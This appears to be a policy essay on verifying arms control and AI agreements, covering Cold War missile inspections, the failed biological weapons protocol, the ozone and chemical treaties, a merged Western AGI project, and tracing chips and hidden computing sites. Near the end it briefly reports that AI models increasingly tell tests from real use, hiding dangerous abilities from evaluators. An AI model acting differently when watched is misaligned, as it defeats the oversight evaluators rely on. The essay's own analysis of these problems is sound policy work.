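The clearest Cold War evidence comes from the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles moved around on launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At a missile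 factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

This is useful evidence because the weapons and the two rivals stayed the same while the inspections changed, but the Soviet leadership changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985, and his government concluded that the military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. The redesign of the inspections may have mattered less than having a leader willing to consider it.

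Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, divide the dual-use problem into two parts. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. A military drone, for example, is much easier to mistake for a civilian one than a battleship is for a civilian ship. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors might see.

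They classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence (16 cases, including warships and artillery) |
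| **They are hard to tell apart** | Inspectors need close access, but states can often tolerate it (6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology) | A "dead zone" in which agreements mostly fail (5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and biotechnology) |

Nuclear technology shows why countries can sometimes reach an agreement even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so somebody has to look inside. But inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use such inspections for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to the nuclear industry. They also recognised that inspections could give the Soviet Union less reason to attack by reassuring it that West Germany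 was not building a bomb.

Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as satellites gained more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for verification. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to count its civilian Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Talks on limiting such weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

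Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. This fits the theory, but five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe sorted the cases themselves. They used written criteria, but some of their decisions are debatable. For instance, they treat aircraft as easy to classify, although Coe and Vaynman quote interwar officials who thought the opposite.

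The two papers also explain the missile limits of 1972 differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos, while its space rockets still used large launch sites. Both changes probably helped. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so the papers' agreement on the general theory is not independent confirmation of it.

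### The attempt to inspect biology

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would help them check compliance. By 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of more than 200 pages. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes three main elements of the text. Countries would declare certain facilities, inspectors would routinely visit them, and any member could request a short-notice investigation if it suspected a violation.

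On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could save it. His speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), described much the same problem as the later theories. Thousands or even tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant to biological weapons, he argued, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a small and almost random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Their visits could still endanger American biodefence research and trade secrets. Even a factory's layout or capacity might be valuable to a competitor.

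Mahley thought negotiators had relied too heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspections. For economic reasons, relatively few plants make the most important ingredients of chemical weapons, and those plants are recognisable because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. But almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do some weapons work. Mahley later called the chemical treaty an "albatross around the neck" of the biological talks (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

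Mahley was more pessimistic than Coe and Vaynman on one point. In their model, inspectors with enough access can always detect cheating, but that much access may be unsafe. Mahley said that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not provide useful or complete information. If he was right, biology could fail the transparency requirement even between states with no secrets to protect.

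Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, who supported the protocol, countered in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that a typical developed country would have to declare only tens of facilities. Their figure is compatible with Mahley's because he counted places where someone could do weapons work, while they counted places that the draft would cover. The difference between the two figures roughly indicates how many sites a cheat could leave undeclared.

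Pearson and colleagues had a better argument when they compared the protocol with the existing convention, which had no routine visits. Inspections that could not reliably catch a determined cheat might still deter a less determined one, or at least make cheating harder. They also pointed out that in 1994 the United States had itself proposed a legally binding system with short-notice on-site measures.

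In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ-production plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to learn how easily somebody else could do so without being noticed. The experiment gave some support to Mahley's position, because it suggested that inspectors could miss such a plant. It was also the kind of defensive project that would have alarmed a rival who discovered it, so the American government had reasons besides protecting trade secrets to avoid inspections.

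### One objector or many

The number of parties appears at first to have had little to do with the collapse of the BWC protocol talks. According to Pearson and colleagues, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had supported the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said the United States was the only country there that did not support the protocol.

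Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway. Decisions required consensus, and several participants were suspected of violating the convention they were supposed to strengthen. Russia proposed that countries could hold certain quantities of dangerous microbes without being presumed to have done wrong. It also wanted the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, to authorise any investigation of a suspected violation. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led an effort to restrict the export controls that Western countries used to keep equipment away from suspected weapons programmes.

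The chairman had rejected some of these demands, so they do not show that his text was bad. American officials had complained that the protocol threatened export controls, but Congress's auditors later concluded that the draft would not have weakened them, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says*. The demands continued, however. In his speech, Mahley quoted a delegation as saying that same week that it expected the final text to drop the references to protecting commercial secrets.

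Other countries may have supported the text partly because they expected the United States to block it, which would have let them appear cooperative without being bound by it, though nobody can now test this. Ward identifies a problem that secrecy creates and more participants make worse. A government with a hidden programme has a strong reason to join negotiations about inspections and weaken them from inside. If each of 55 governments had an independent 2% chance of running such a programme, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. Under a consensus rule, that one government could block an agreement.

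### How suspicion adds up

The same calculation applies to a state worried about its rivals. If each rival has a 2% chance of hiding a programme, the chance that at least one of n rivals is hiding one is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 2% with one rival, 8% with four and 32% with nineteen. A state that would race once that chance passed 10%, as in an earlier example, would hold back with five such rivals but race with six, even though it had learned nothing bad about any of them.

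As with vetoes, these figures assume that each rival decides independently. If the nineteen rivals either all had programmes or all had none, the chance of at least one programme would stay at 2%, but if there were any, the state would face nineteen at once.

The count also treats every rival as equally dangerous. Suppose one of the nineteen is technically advanced, and a hidden programme there would have a 50% chance of producing a decisive weapon before anyone noticed, compared with 1% in each of the other eighteen. The advanced rival then contributes 2% × 50%, or 1 percentage point, to the risk of a secret breakout, and the others together contribute 0.36 points. Removing ten of the weaker rivals would reduce the total only from 1.36% to 1.16%, while inspecting the advanced rival well enough to halve its share would reduce it to 0.86%.

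Coe and Vaynman similarly conclude that states able to arm quickly need closer inspection. If the technology also becomes easier to use, countries that posed little threat may start to matter even if the number of rivals stays the same.

Large agreements often apply one standard of inspection to everybody, but there may be no standard that works for every country, even if each has a level that would work for it individually. Suppose inspections of country A must have at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation to reassure the others, and A can safely allow up to 80%. The range for B is 50% to 70%, and for C it is 75% to 90%. A common standard would have to be at least 75% to reassure the others about C, but B can't safely allow more than 70%.

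An additional party can only narrow the range of common standards that everyone accepts or leave it unchanged. As with Tsebelis's veto holders, it makes no difference if the newcomer accepts every standard the others already agree on. In the 2001 talks, the United States probably had one of the lowest limits on how much inspection it would accept, since Mahley said it had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant. Setting different standards for different countries would help, but governments that have to accept stricter inspections than their rivals will want something in return.

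### When the alarm is usually wrong

Inspectors can also accuse compliant parties of cheating. Suppose a test catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of compliant parties, and that 2% of parties are cheating, as before. Of 1,000 parties, 20 are cheats, and the test catches 16 of them. The other 980 are compliant, but the test flags 49 of them. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about a quarter, are correct.

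The test is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability that a party is cheating from 2% to 25%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.4%. But an alarm does not justify ending an agreement. The chance of at least one false alarm in each round of testing is 5% with one compliant rival and 62% with nineteen. With that many rivals, a policy of abandoning the agreement after any alarm would probably end it within a couple of rounds.

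Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms, but they note that a high rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that might face punishment even if it complied would have less reason to comply. Mahley similarly worried that countries or competitors might make unfounded accusations that a firm could disprove only by revealing its secrets.

If inspectors test the 65 flagged parties again, with the same accuracy and independent errors, they flag about 13 of the 16 cheats and 2 or 3 of the 49 innocent parties, so about 84% of the parties flagged twice are cheating. But the two tests together catch only 64% of all cheats, and the second test lengthens the detection lag. It also requires more access, which can worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. If the same harmless equipment causes false alarms in both tests, the second will help much less.

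### One inspectorate for everyone

If every party inspects every other, n parties need n(n − 1) separate inspection arrangements. A shared inspectorate needs only n, one for each party. The table also gives the average number of false alarms per round if everyone complies and each inspection has a 5% error rate.

| Parties | Separate arrangements | Arrangements with a shared inspectorate | False alarms, separate | False alarms, shared |
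|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 380 | 20 | 19 | 1 |

A shared inspectorate doesn't reduce the number of inspection arrangements between two parties, but with twenty parties it avoids 360 of them. The parties could use some of the saved effort for more careful inspections. But separate teams might catch a cheat that a single team would miss, and a shared inspectorate with a flawed method would mislead everyone. In practice the difference is probably smaller than the table suggests, because separate teams would often visit the same buildings and make the same mistakes.

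A shared inspectorate can also protect secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside body could have full access but report only whether a state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, and it would keep nineteen other governments from learning about a country's defences.

For inspection to work, every party has to believe that the inspectorate will report violations honestly and keep everything else confidential. Both become harder to believe as membership grows. More governments will want their own nationals on the staff, and any of those inspectors might be working for an intelligence service. Iraq's experience with the CIA gave other governments good reason to be wary of this. The IAEA reduces the problem by letting a country refuse particular inspectors, although a country with something to hide could use the same right to delay an inspection.

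A shared inspectorate reduces the number of inspection arrangements, but the parties still have to agree on who controls it and what it does. In the biological weapons talks, many developing countries wanted the inspectorate's staff to help them with laboratory safety and training. According to Ward, their proposal would have let requests for this help replace randomly selected inspections, possibly all of them in some years. Mahley said that regular visits to every declared facility would need an organisation so large, with such rare skills, that no delegation would consider it.

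## When wider participation makes governance easier

The treaty that created an international inspectorate for chemical weapons has 193 member states, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has even more. Critics of the claim that more participants make governance harder cite agreements like these to argue that the number of signatories is a poor measure of difficulty. They think a few capable states usually decide whether an agreement is possible, and once those states agree, extra members can make it stronger.

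### A few states can lead many

Many scholars of international relations used to believe that cooperation needed a hegemon, a dominant state that gained enough from order to provide it for everyone. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that a small group of states could also provide order. As a dominant state declines, the next-largest states can no longer rely on it to do so alone, so they have more reason to contribute.

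Suppose each country that contributes pays 9 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A lone contributor loses 7. Five contributors each receive 10 and pay 9, so each gains 1 whether the world contains ten countries or 200. Political scientists call these five a k-group, where k is the smallest number of countries that gain from cooperating even if nobody else does.

Each of the five would like the other four to carry on without it, but four contributors would lose 1 each, so they would have good reason to stop, and the one that left would end up with nothing. A group of exactly five can therefore hold together. Barrett's test of which threats are credible also gives a limit of five with these numbers, though he saw such limits as bad news. Five of 200 equal countries that share a problem can provide only a fortieth of the possible effort, but five countries that own most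 of the world's factories or weapons can do most of what is needed themselves.

In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (1989), Joanne Gowa defended the older theory. She doubted that a small group could reliably replace a dominant state, because each member's choice depends on what the others will do, which it can't fully know. The five countries in the example face this problem too, since none should start unless it expects the other four to join.

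The economic institutions created after 1945 were open to almost any country, but a few great powers did much of the bargaining inside them. Miles Kahler called this minilateralism in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992). In the early rounds of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government usually negotiated its tariff on a product with the product's main exporter, then extended the result to every member. Robert Falkner adds in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (2015) that the talks took place largely out of public view, which shielded negotiators from industries that wanted protection.

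Kahler also thought that larger negotiations could work if governments organised them well. About 150 states negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention between 1973 and 1982. Committee chairs drafted a single text for everyone to amend, and smaller groups did much of the bargaining, which kept the talks manageable. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, but the United States voted against it because of the convention's rules on deep-seabed mining. A 1994 agreement rewrote those rules and brought in most other industrial countries, but the United States has still not joined.

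Snidal later questioned whether the number of parties is a fixed obstacle. *The Politics of Scope* (Snidal, 1994) notes that communities that successfully manage shared resources such as fisheries control their own membership, either by excluding people or by making them contribute. Governments can likewise choose how many others to admit. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) also treats membership as a design choice, but still lists large numbers of participants among the things that complicate cooperation. Some problems require action by everyone, so governments cannot split them into smaller deals.

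### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The negotiators thus cared more about the members' share of consumption than about their number.

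The protocol also discouraged countries from staying out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was complying with the protocol anyway.

Trade measures like these can give countries more reason to join as membership grows. To use invented numbers, suppose joining costs a country 12 a year, and each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.3. With 30 members, staying out costs 9, so the country stays out. With 50 members, it costs 15, so the country joins. Once membership passes 40, further growth makes leaving less attractive, unlike in the coalition models described earlier. Reaching 40 is the difficult part, and the two-thirds condition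 helped because no country had to begin until most of the market was ready.

Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but Kahler, citing the American negotiator Richard Benedick, notes that only fourteen had become parties by 1989. China and India expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for expensive substitutes. In London in 1990, the richer members agreed to a fund of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

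It is hard to tell how much of this growth the trade measures caused, because the fund appeared at almost the same time. The two probably worked together, since the fund lowered the cost of joining while the trade measures raised the cost of refusing. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009, and the parties to it have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), from the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world.

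Low costs seem to have mattered more than wide participation at first. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could have substitutes ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Companies that expected to sell the substitutes then had less reason to resist regulation, and some reason to want it to cover their foreign competitors.

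Like the Montreal Protocol, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, grew out of a near-universal UN convention, and many of the same governments negotiated it. But cutting fossil fuels was much more expensive than replacing CFCs, and Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries outside the agreement. Despite broad participation in the talks, the United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew, and Falkner calls it ineffective.

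Low costs and substitutes explain why the first members acted, but wide membership mattered more for the later results. If China and India had stayed out and built large CFC industries, they could have cancelled much of what the first members achieved. The spread of membership helps explain why production did not simply move elsewhere.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), monitors the destruction and makes routine visits to chemical plants. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

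The treaty also required members to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members from 2000. This gave the American chemical industry a reason to support a treaty that would send inspectors into its factories. Its trade association warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few states that have not become parties.

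Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. Russia and the United States had held more than 90% of the total, so most of the destruction depended on the cooperation of two of the 193 members. The two countries had already signed an agreement in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, more than two years before the convention was ready to sign.

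Destroying the declared stocks did not end the use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after the country joined. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Six months later, somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

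The Syrian case shows that a large membership can help governance but still leave some of the work to the great powers. While the United States was threatening air strikes, American and Russian diplomats negotiated the terms of Syria's disarmament in a few days. They did not have to invent a process, because the OPCW already had inspectors, rules and the confidence of most governments. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The convention lets a two-thirds majority make this decision, whereas a consensus rule would have let one objector block it.

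As with CFCs, the largest possessors could do without the banned product, because they had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones. In 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Syrian government had fewer alternatives and was fighting for its survival, which may help explain why it broke the ban. Near-universal membership gave other states a way to investigate and punish Syria but did not remove Syria's reasons for cheating.

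### Havens, information and acceptance

Adding countries to a ban can help most when the banned work is easy to move. Suppose ten countries could host a particular kind of laboratory, and each now has a tenth of the work. If the work cannot move, each country that signs stops a tenth of it. If it can move freely, all of it can go to the one country that hasn't signed, so the first nine signatures may stop nothing, and the tenth would then stop more than the other nine together.

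In the 1980s, Iraq exploited gaps between countries' export controls. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran–Iraq War, several Western governments restricted exports of the ingredients, but their controls differed and Iraq could look for other suppliers. In 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together to align their controls. This became the Australia Group, which now has more than 40 members. It did not need every country to join, because relatively few made the ingredients at first. But as chemical industries spread, the group would have left more gaps if it had stayed small.

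Members can also provide information. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11, which members of the Montreal Protocol should have stopped producing by 2010, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group separately found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the chemical. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

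Campaigners and monitoring stations in neighbouring countries revealed the problem, which had not appeared in China's own reporting or the protocol's official statistics. But South Korea and Japan could have measured the air without belonging to the same treaty, and few banned activities release a gas that can be detected hundreds of kilometres away. Membership probably mattered more after the discovery, because China had accepted an obligation that others could ask it to meet.

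Wider participation also makes the people and governments that must follow the rules more likely to accept them. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all the parties produced little. Leaders of the United States, China, India and a few other countries then met separately and agreed on a short accord. Falkner gives this as evidence that small groups bargain more efficiently. Yet several excluded governments objected so strongly to the procedure that the full conference only "took note" of the accord. It took another year to bring the accord's main elements into the UN process, which offset some of the time the small group had saved.

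A large number of supporters can also help a rule survive domestic politics. Olson's free-rider argument suggests that large groups should lobby poorly. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray show in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) that this depends on how quickly the burden of lobbying rises with effort. If doubling an individual's effort quadruples the burden, someone who stands to gain half as much will make half as much effort. When a group competing for a fixed sum of money doubles in size, each member's share and effort therefore halve, and the group's total effort stays the same. If part of the prize is something all members can enjoy together, such as clean air, each person's effort falls by less than half, so the larger group lobbies harder. People who share an interest in safety could therefore gain influence as their numbers grow, provided they can organise.

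### Clubs, gradual admission and universal treaties

These benefits do not require every country to take part from the beginning. Governments can start with a small club and keep it small, start with one and admit others gradually, or negotiate with everyone.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club | Capable states can bargain quickly | Outsiders may host the banned work or reject the rules | Australia Group in 1985 |
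| Gradual admission | Early members can set a demanding standard | Important latecomers can ask for concessions | Montreal Protocol |
| Universal negotiation | All states can shape the terms | Talks are slow, and a powerful state may still refuse | Law of the Sea |

Agreements often combine drafting by a small group with wide participation. About 40 governments drafted most of the Chemical Weapons Convention before it opened to all countries for signature.

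Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* models an agreement that admits members gradually. This approach works best if latecomers need the agreement more than its members need them. Later entrants to the European Community wanted access to its market. China and India, however, could threaten the ozone layer by staying out of the ozone agreement, so its founders paid them to join and gave them extra time to comply. The extra time delayed the eventual ban, but the money did not weaken it.

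Trade data give some support to the idea that agreements become shallower as they add members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* compares actual trade between countries with the trade predicted from their size, distance and other characteristics. It finds that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect eventually became too small to distinguish from zero. But the founders were unusual countries, and tariffs had already fallen a long way by the time many others joined, so something other than the growth in membership may explain the decline.

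The size of the leading state may affect which approach governments choose. In a model by Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), a large leader builds a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, while a smaller leader builds a broader coalition with lighter commitments. If the model is right, the distribution of power can produce broad membership and shallow rules together, even if neither causes the other.

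Clubs also have to decide who belongs. Moisés Naím's *Think small to tackle the world's problems* recommends inviting the smallest number of countries that can make a large difference. He puts the number at 21 for nuclear proliferation. He concedes that countries left out will call the approach undemocratic, and wants clubs to admit any country that accepts the original rules. But countries that join later would have no say in those rules.

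Falkner found proposals for climate clubs with between two and twenty members. China, the United States, the European Union, Russia and India are among the top ten for emissions, economic output and population. Japan, Canada and Brazil make the top ten on two of these measures, and Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and several others on one. The choice of measure therefore determines which countries are members, so governments may argue about it as hard as they would have argued about the treaty. A club of the most ambitious countries might leave out some of the largest polluters.

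### The costs of a single developer

All of this concerns the number of parties to an agreement. Some people have proposed reducing the number of developers instead, by merging the leading Western efforts to build AGI into one project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it cautions against confidence either way.

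The main argument for merging, which comes from the racing models, is that companies with no Western rivals would have less reason to neglect safety. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they may be weaker than they look. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Gan's open-source result is another reason to doubt that a merger is the only remedy, since labs that shared everything would also have less to gain by racing.

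A merger would also remove the people best placed to notice misconduct. Rival companies have the expertise to examine one another's systems and a commercial motive to expose their faults. With only one project, fewer outsiders could tell whether its leaders had made an AI secretly loyal to themselves. Forethought worries that this lack of scrutiny, combined with close ties to the US government, would make a coup easier. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a lack of independent scrutiny can matter even without a coup.

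Customers would lose bargaining power too. Competing companies have to sell good products to keep up with one another, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. The government could require it to share them, or add other checks, but Forethought points out that policy is easier to reverse than competition. Whoever controlled the project might also become powerful enough to ignore the checks.

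The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is five years from AGI and China is six, and that pooling Western computing power would save the United States a year. If China responds by speeding up six months, the American lead grows from 12 months to 18, and the project has more time to be careful. If China speeds up 18 months, the lead shrinks to six. Forethought thinks China would probably respond strongly, perhaps by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. It adds that a project created to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down even with a large lead.

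A project shared between countries might alarm rivals less. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. They think it would require less intrusive monitoring than limits on many national programmes, but might erode national sovereignty. It could also be hard to scrutinise, since no outside developer would have comparable expertise.

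There is little direct evidence for any of these arguments, because nobody has tried to centralise a technology like AGI. Forethought thinks that how well a project is designed probably matters more than whether there is one project or several. It also suggests a middle option, in which a central project would train and test the basic models but would have to share versions close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access.

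## How far the two claims hold for AI

Merging the Western AGI projects would reduce the number of developers, but it isn't obvious how many there are now. The total depends on which part of the supply chain one considers and whether one counts firms or countries.

### Many firms, two leading countries

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips that they own or rent from cloud providers. Other firms supply the machines, memory and assembly that chipmakers need. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data available in July 2026 to measure how concentrated these markets were.

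The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give 4 × 0.25² × 10,000, or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated.

| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
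|---|---|---|
| Organisations that produce frontier models (2025) | 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models, by provider | 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 10,000 | 1 |

There are far fewer leading countries than leading firms. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data, American organisations released 68, and the rest of the world released 17. These counts give a concentration index of about 4,100 by country, the same as if 2.4 countries had released equal shares. Akimitsu gives 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models.

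A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as a breakthrough, so it can't show which country is ahead. Usage data also suggest that two countries dominate. Chinese developers' models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and American ones for 33%, though OpenRouter's customers may not be typical.

The number of countries matters more than the number of firms for a treaty, and an agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of recent frontier models. The number of firms matters more for national laws and the commercial race inside each country.

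An agreement between two governments might still need help from others. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch. TSMC, which does about 90% of advanced packaging, is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. These companies' records could help inspectors trace new chips. Adding these participants would make an agreement easier to monitor if they cooperated, but it would also give each of them some power to obstruct it.

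Concentrated supply also gives the two leading countries ways to hurt each other. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States. Measures like these could punish a country that broke an AI agreement without harming those that kept it. But a government that already restricts exports for other reasons has fewer new restrictions it can threaten to impose.

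### Unreleased models and small experiments

A rival can usually test a model once a company releases it, but by then the company may have been using it internally for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The gap may be longer or shorter at other companies, and one example from 2023 is weak evidence of current practice.

Even a modest delay can make releases a poor guide to who is ahead. Suppose a leader releases a model six months before its rival releases an equally good one. If each might have held its model back for two to eight months, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden interval like this can make it advantageous to cheat on an agreement.

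It is also hard to prove that an unreleased model no longer exists. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of just a few can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to convince anyone that it had deleted every copy.

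A developer may not fully know what its own unreleased model can do, so even an honest account to a rival government could be wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Early research on algorithms is even easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

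The other half of the innovations needed more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret programme would therefore need larger tests at some point, and these would be easier to notice. It would also need researchers, and an intelligence agency might notice if some of the best ones disappeared from public view. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers are relevant to frontier AI.

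This second clue will become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research. A government can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, without recruiting anyone. Scher points out that inspectors could also monitor AI systems more closely than people, since this raises fewer legal and moral objections, but they would have to know where the systems were running.

### Computing sites

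Large computing sites are easier to find because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The table scales this figure to sites of other sizes and adds assessments from Scher and from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements.

| Computing power in H100-equivalents | Approximate power draw | Chance of finding a hidden site |
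|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 MW | No known method would reliably find them all |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Nobody could completely rule one out |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Difficult to conceal, but still impossible to rule out completely |

A mid-sized site could go unnoticed among ordinary data centres, since about 500 worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW in 2023. A state could also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify* mentions military reactors, some of which can generate over 100 MW.

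Chip sales provide another check. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves around a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster, although a million missing chips are more likely to be in many places than in one. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

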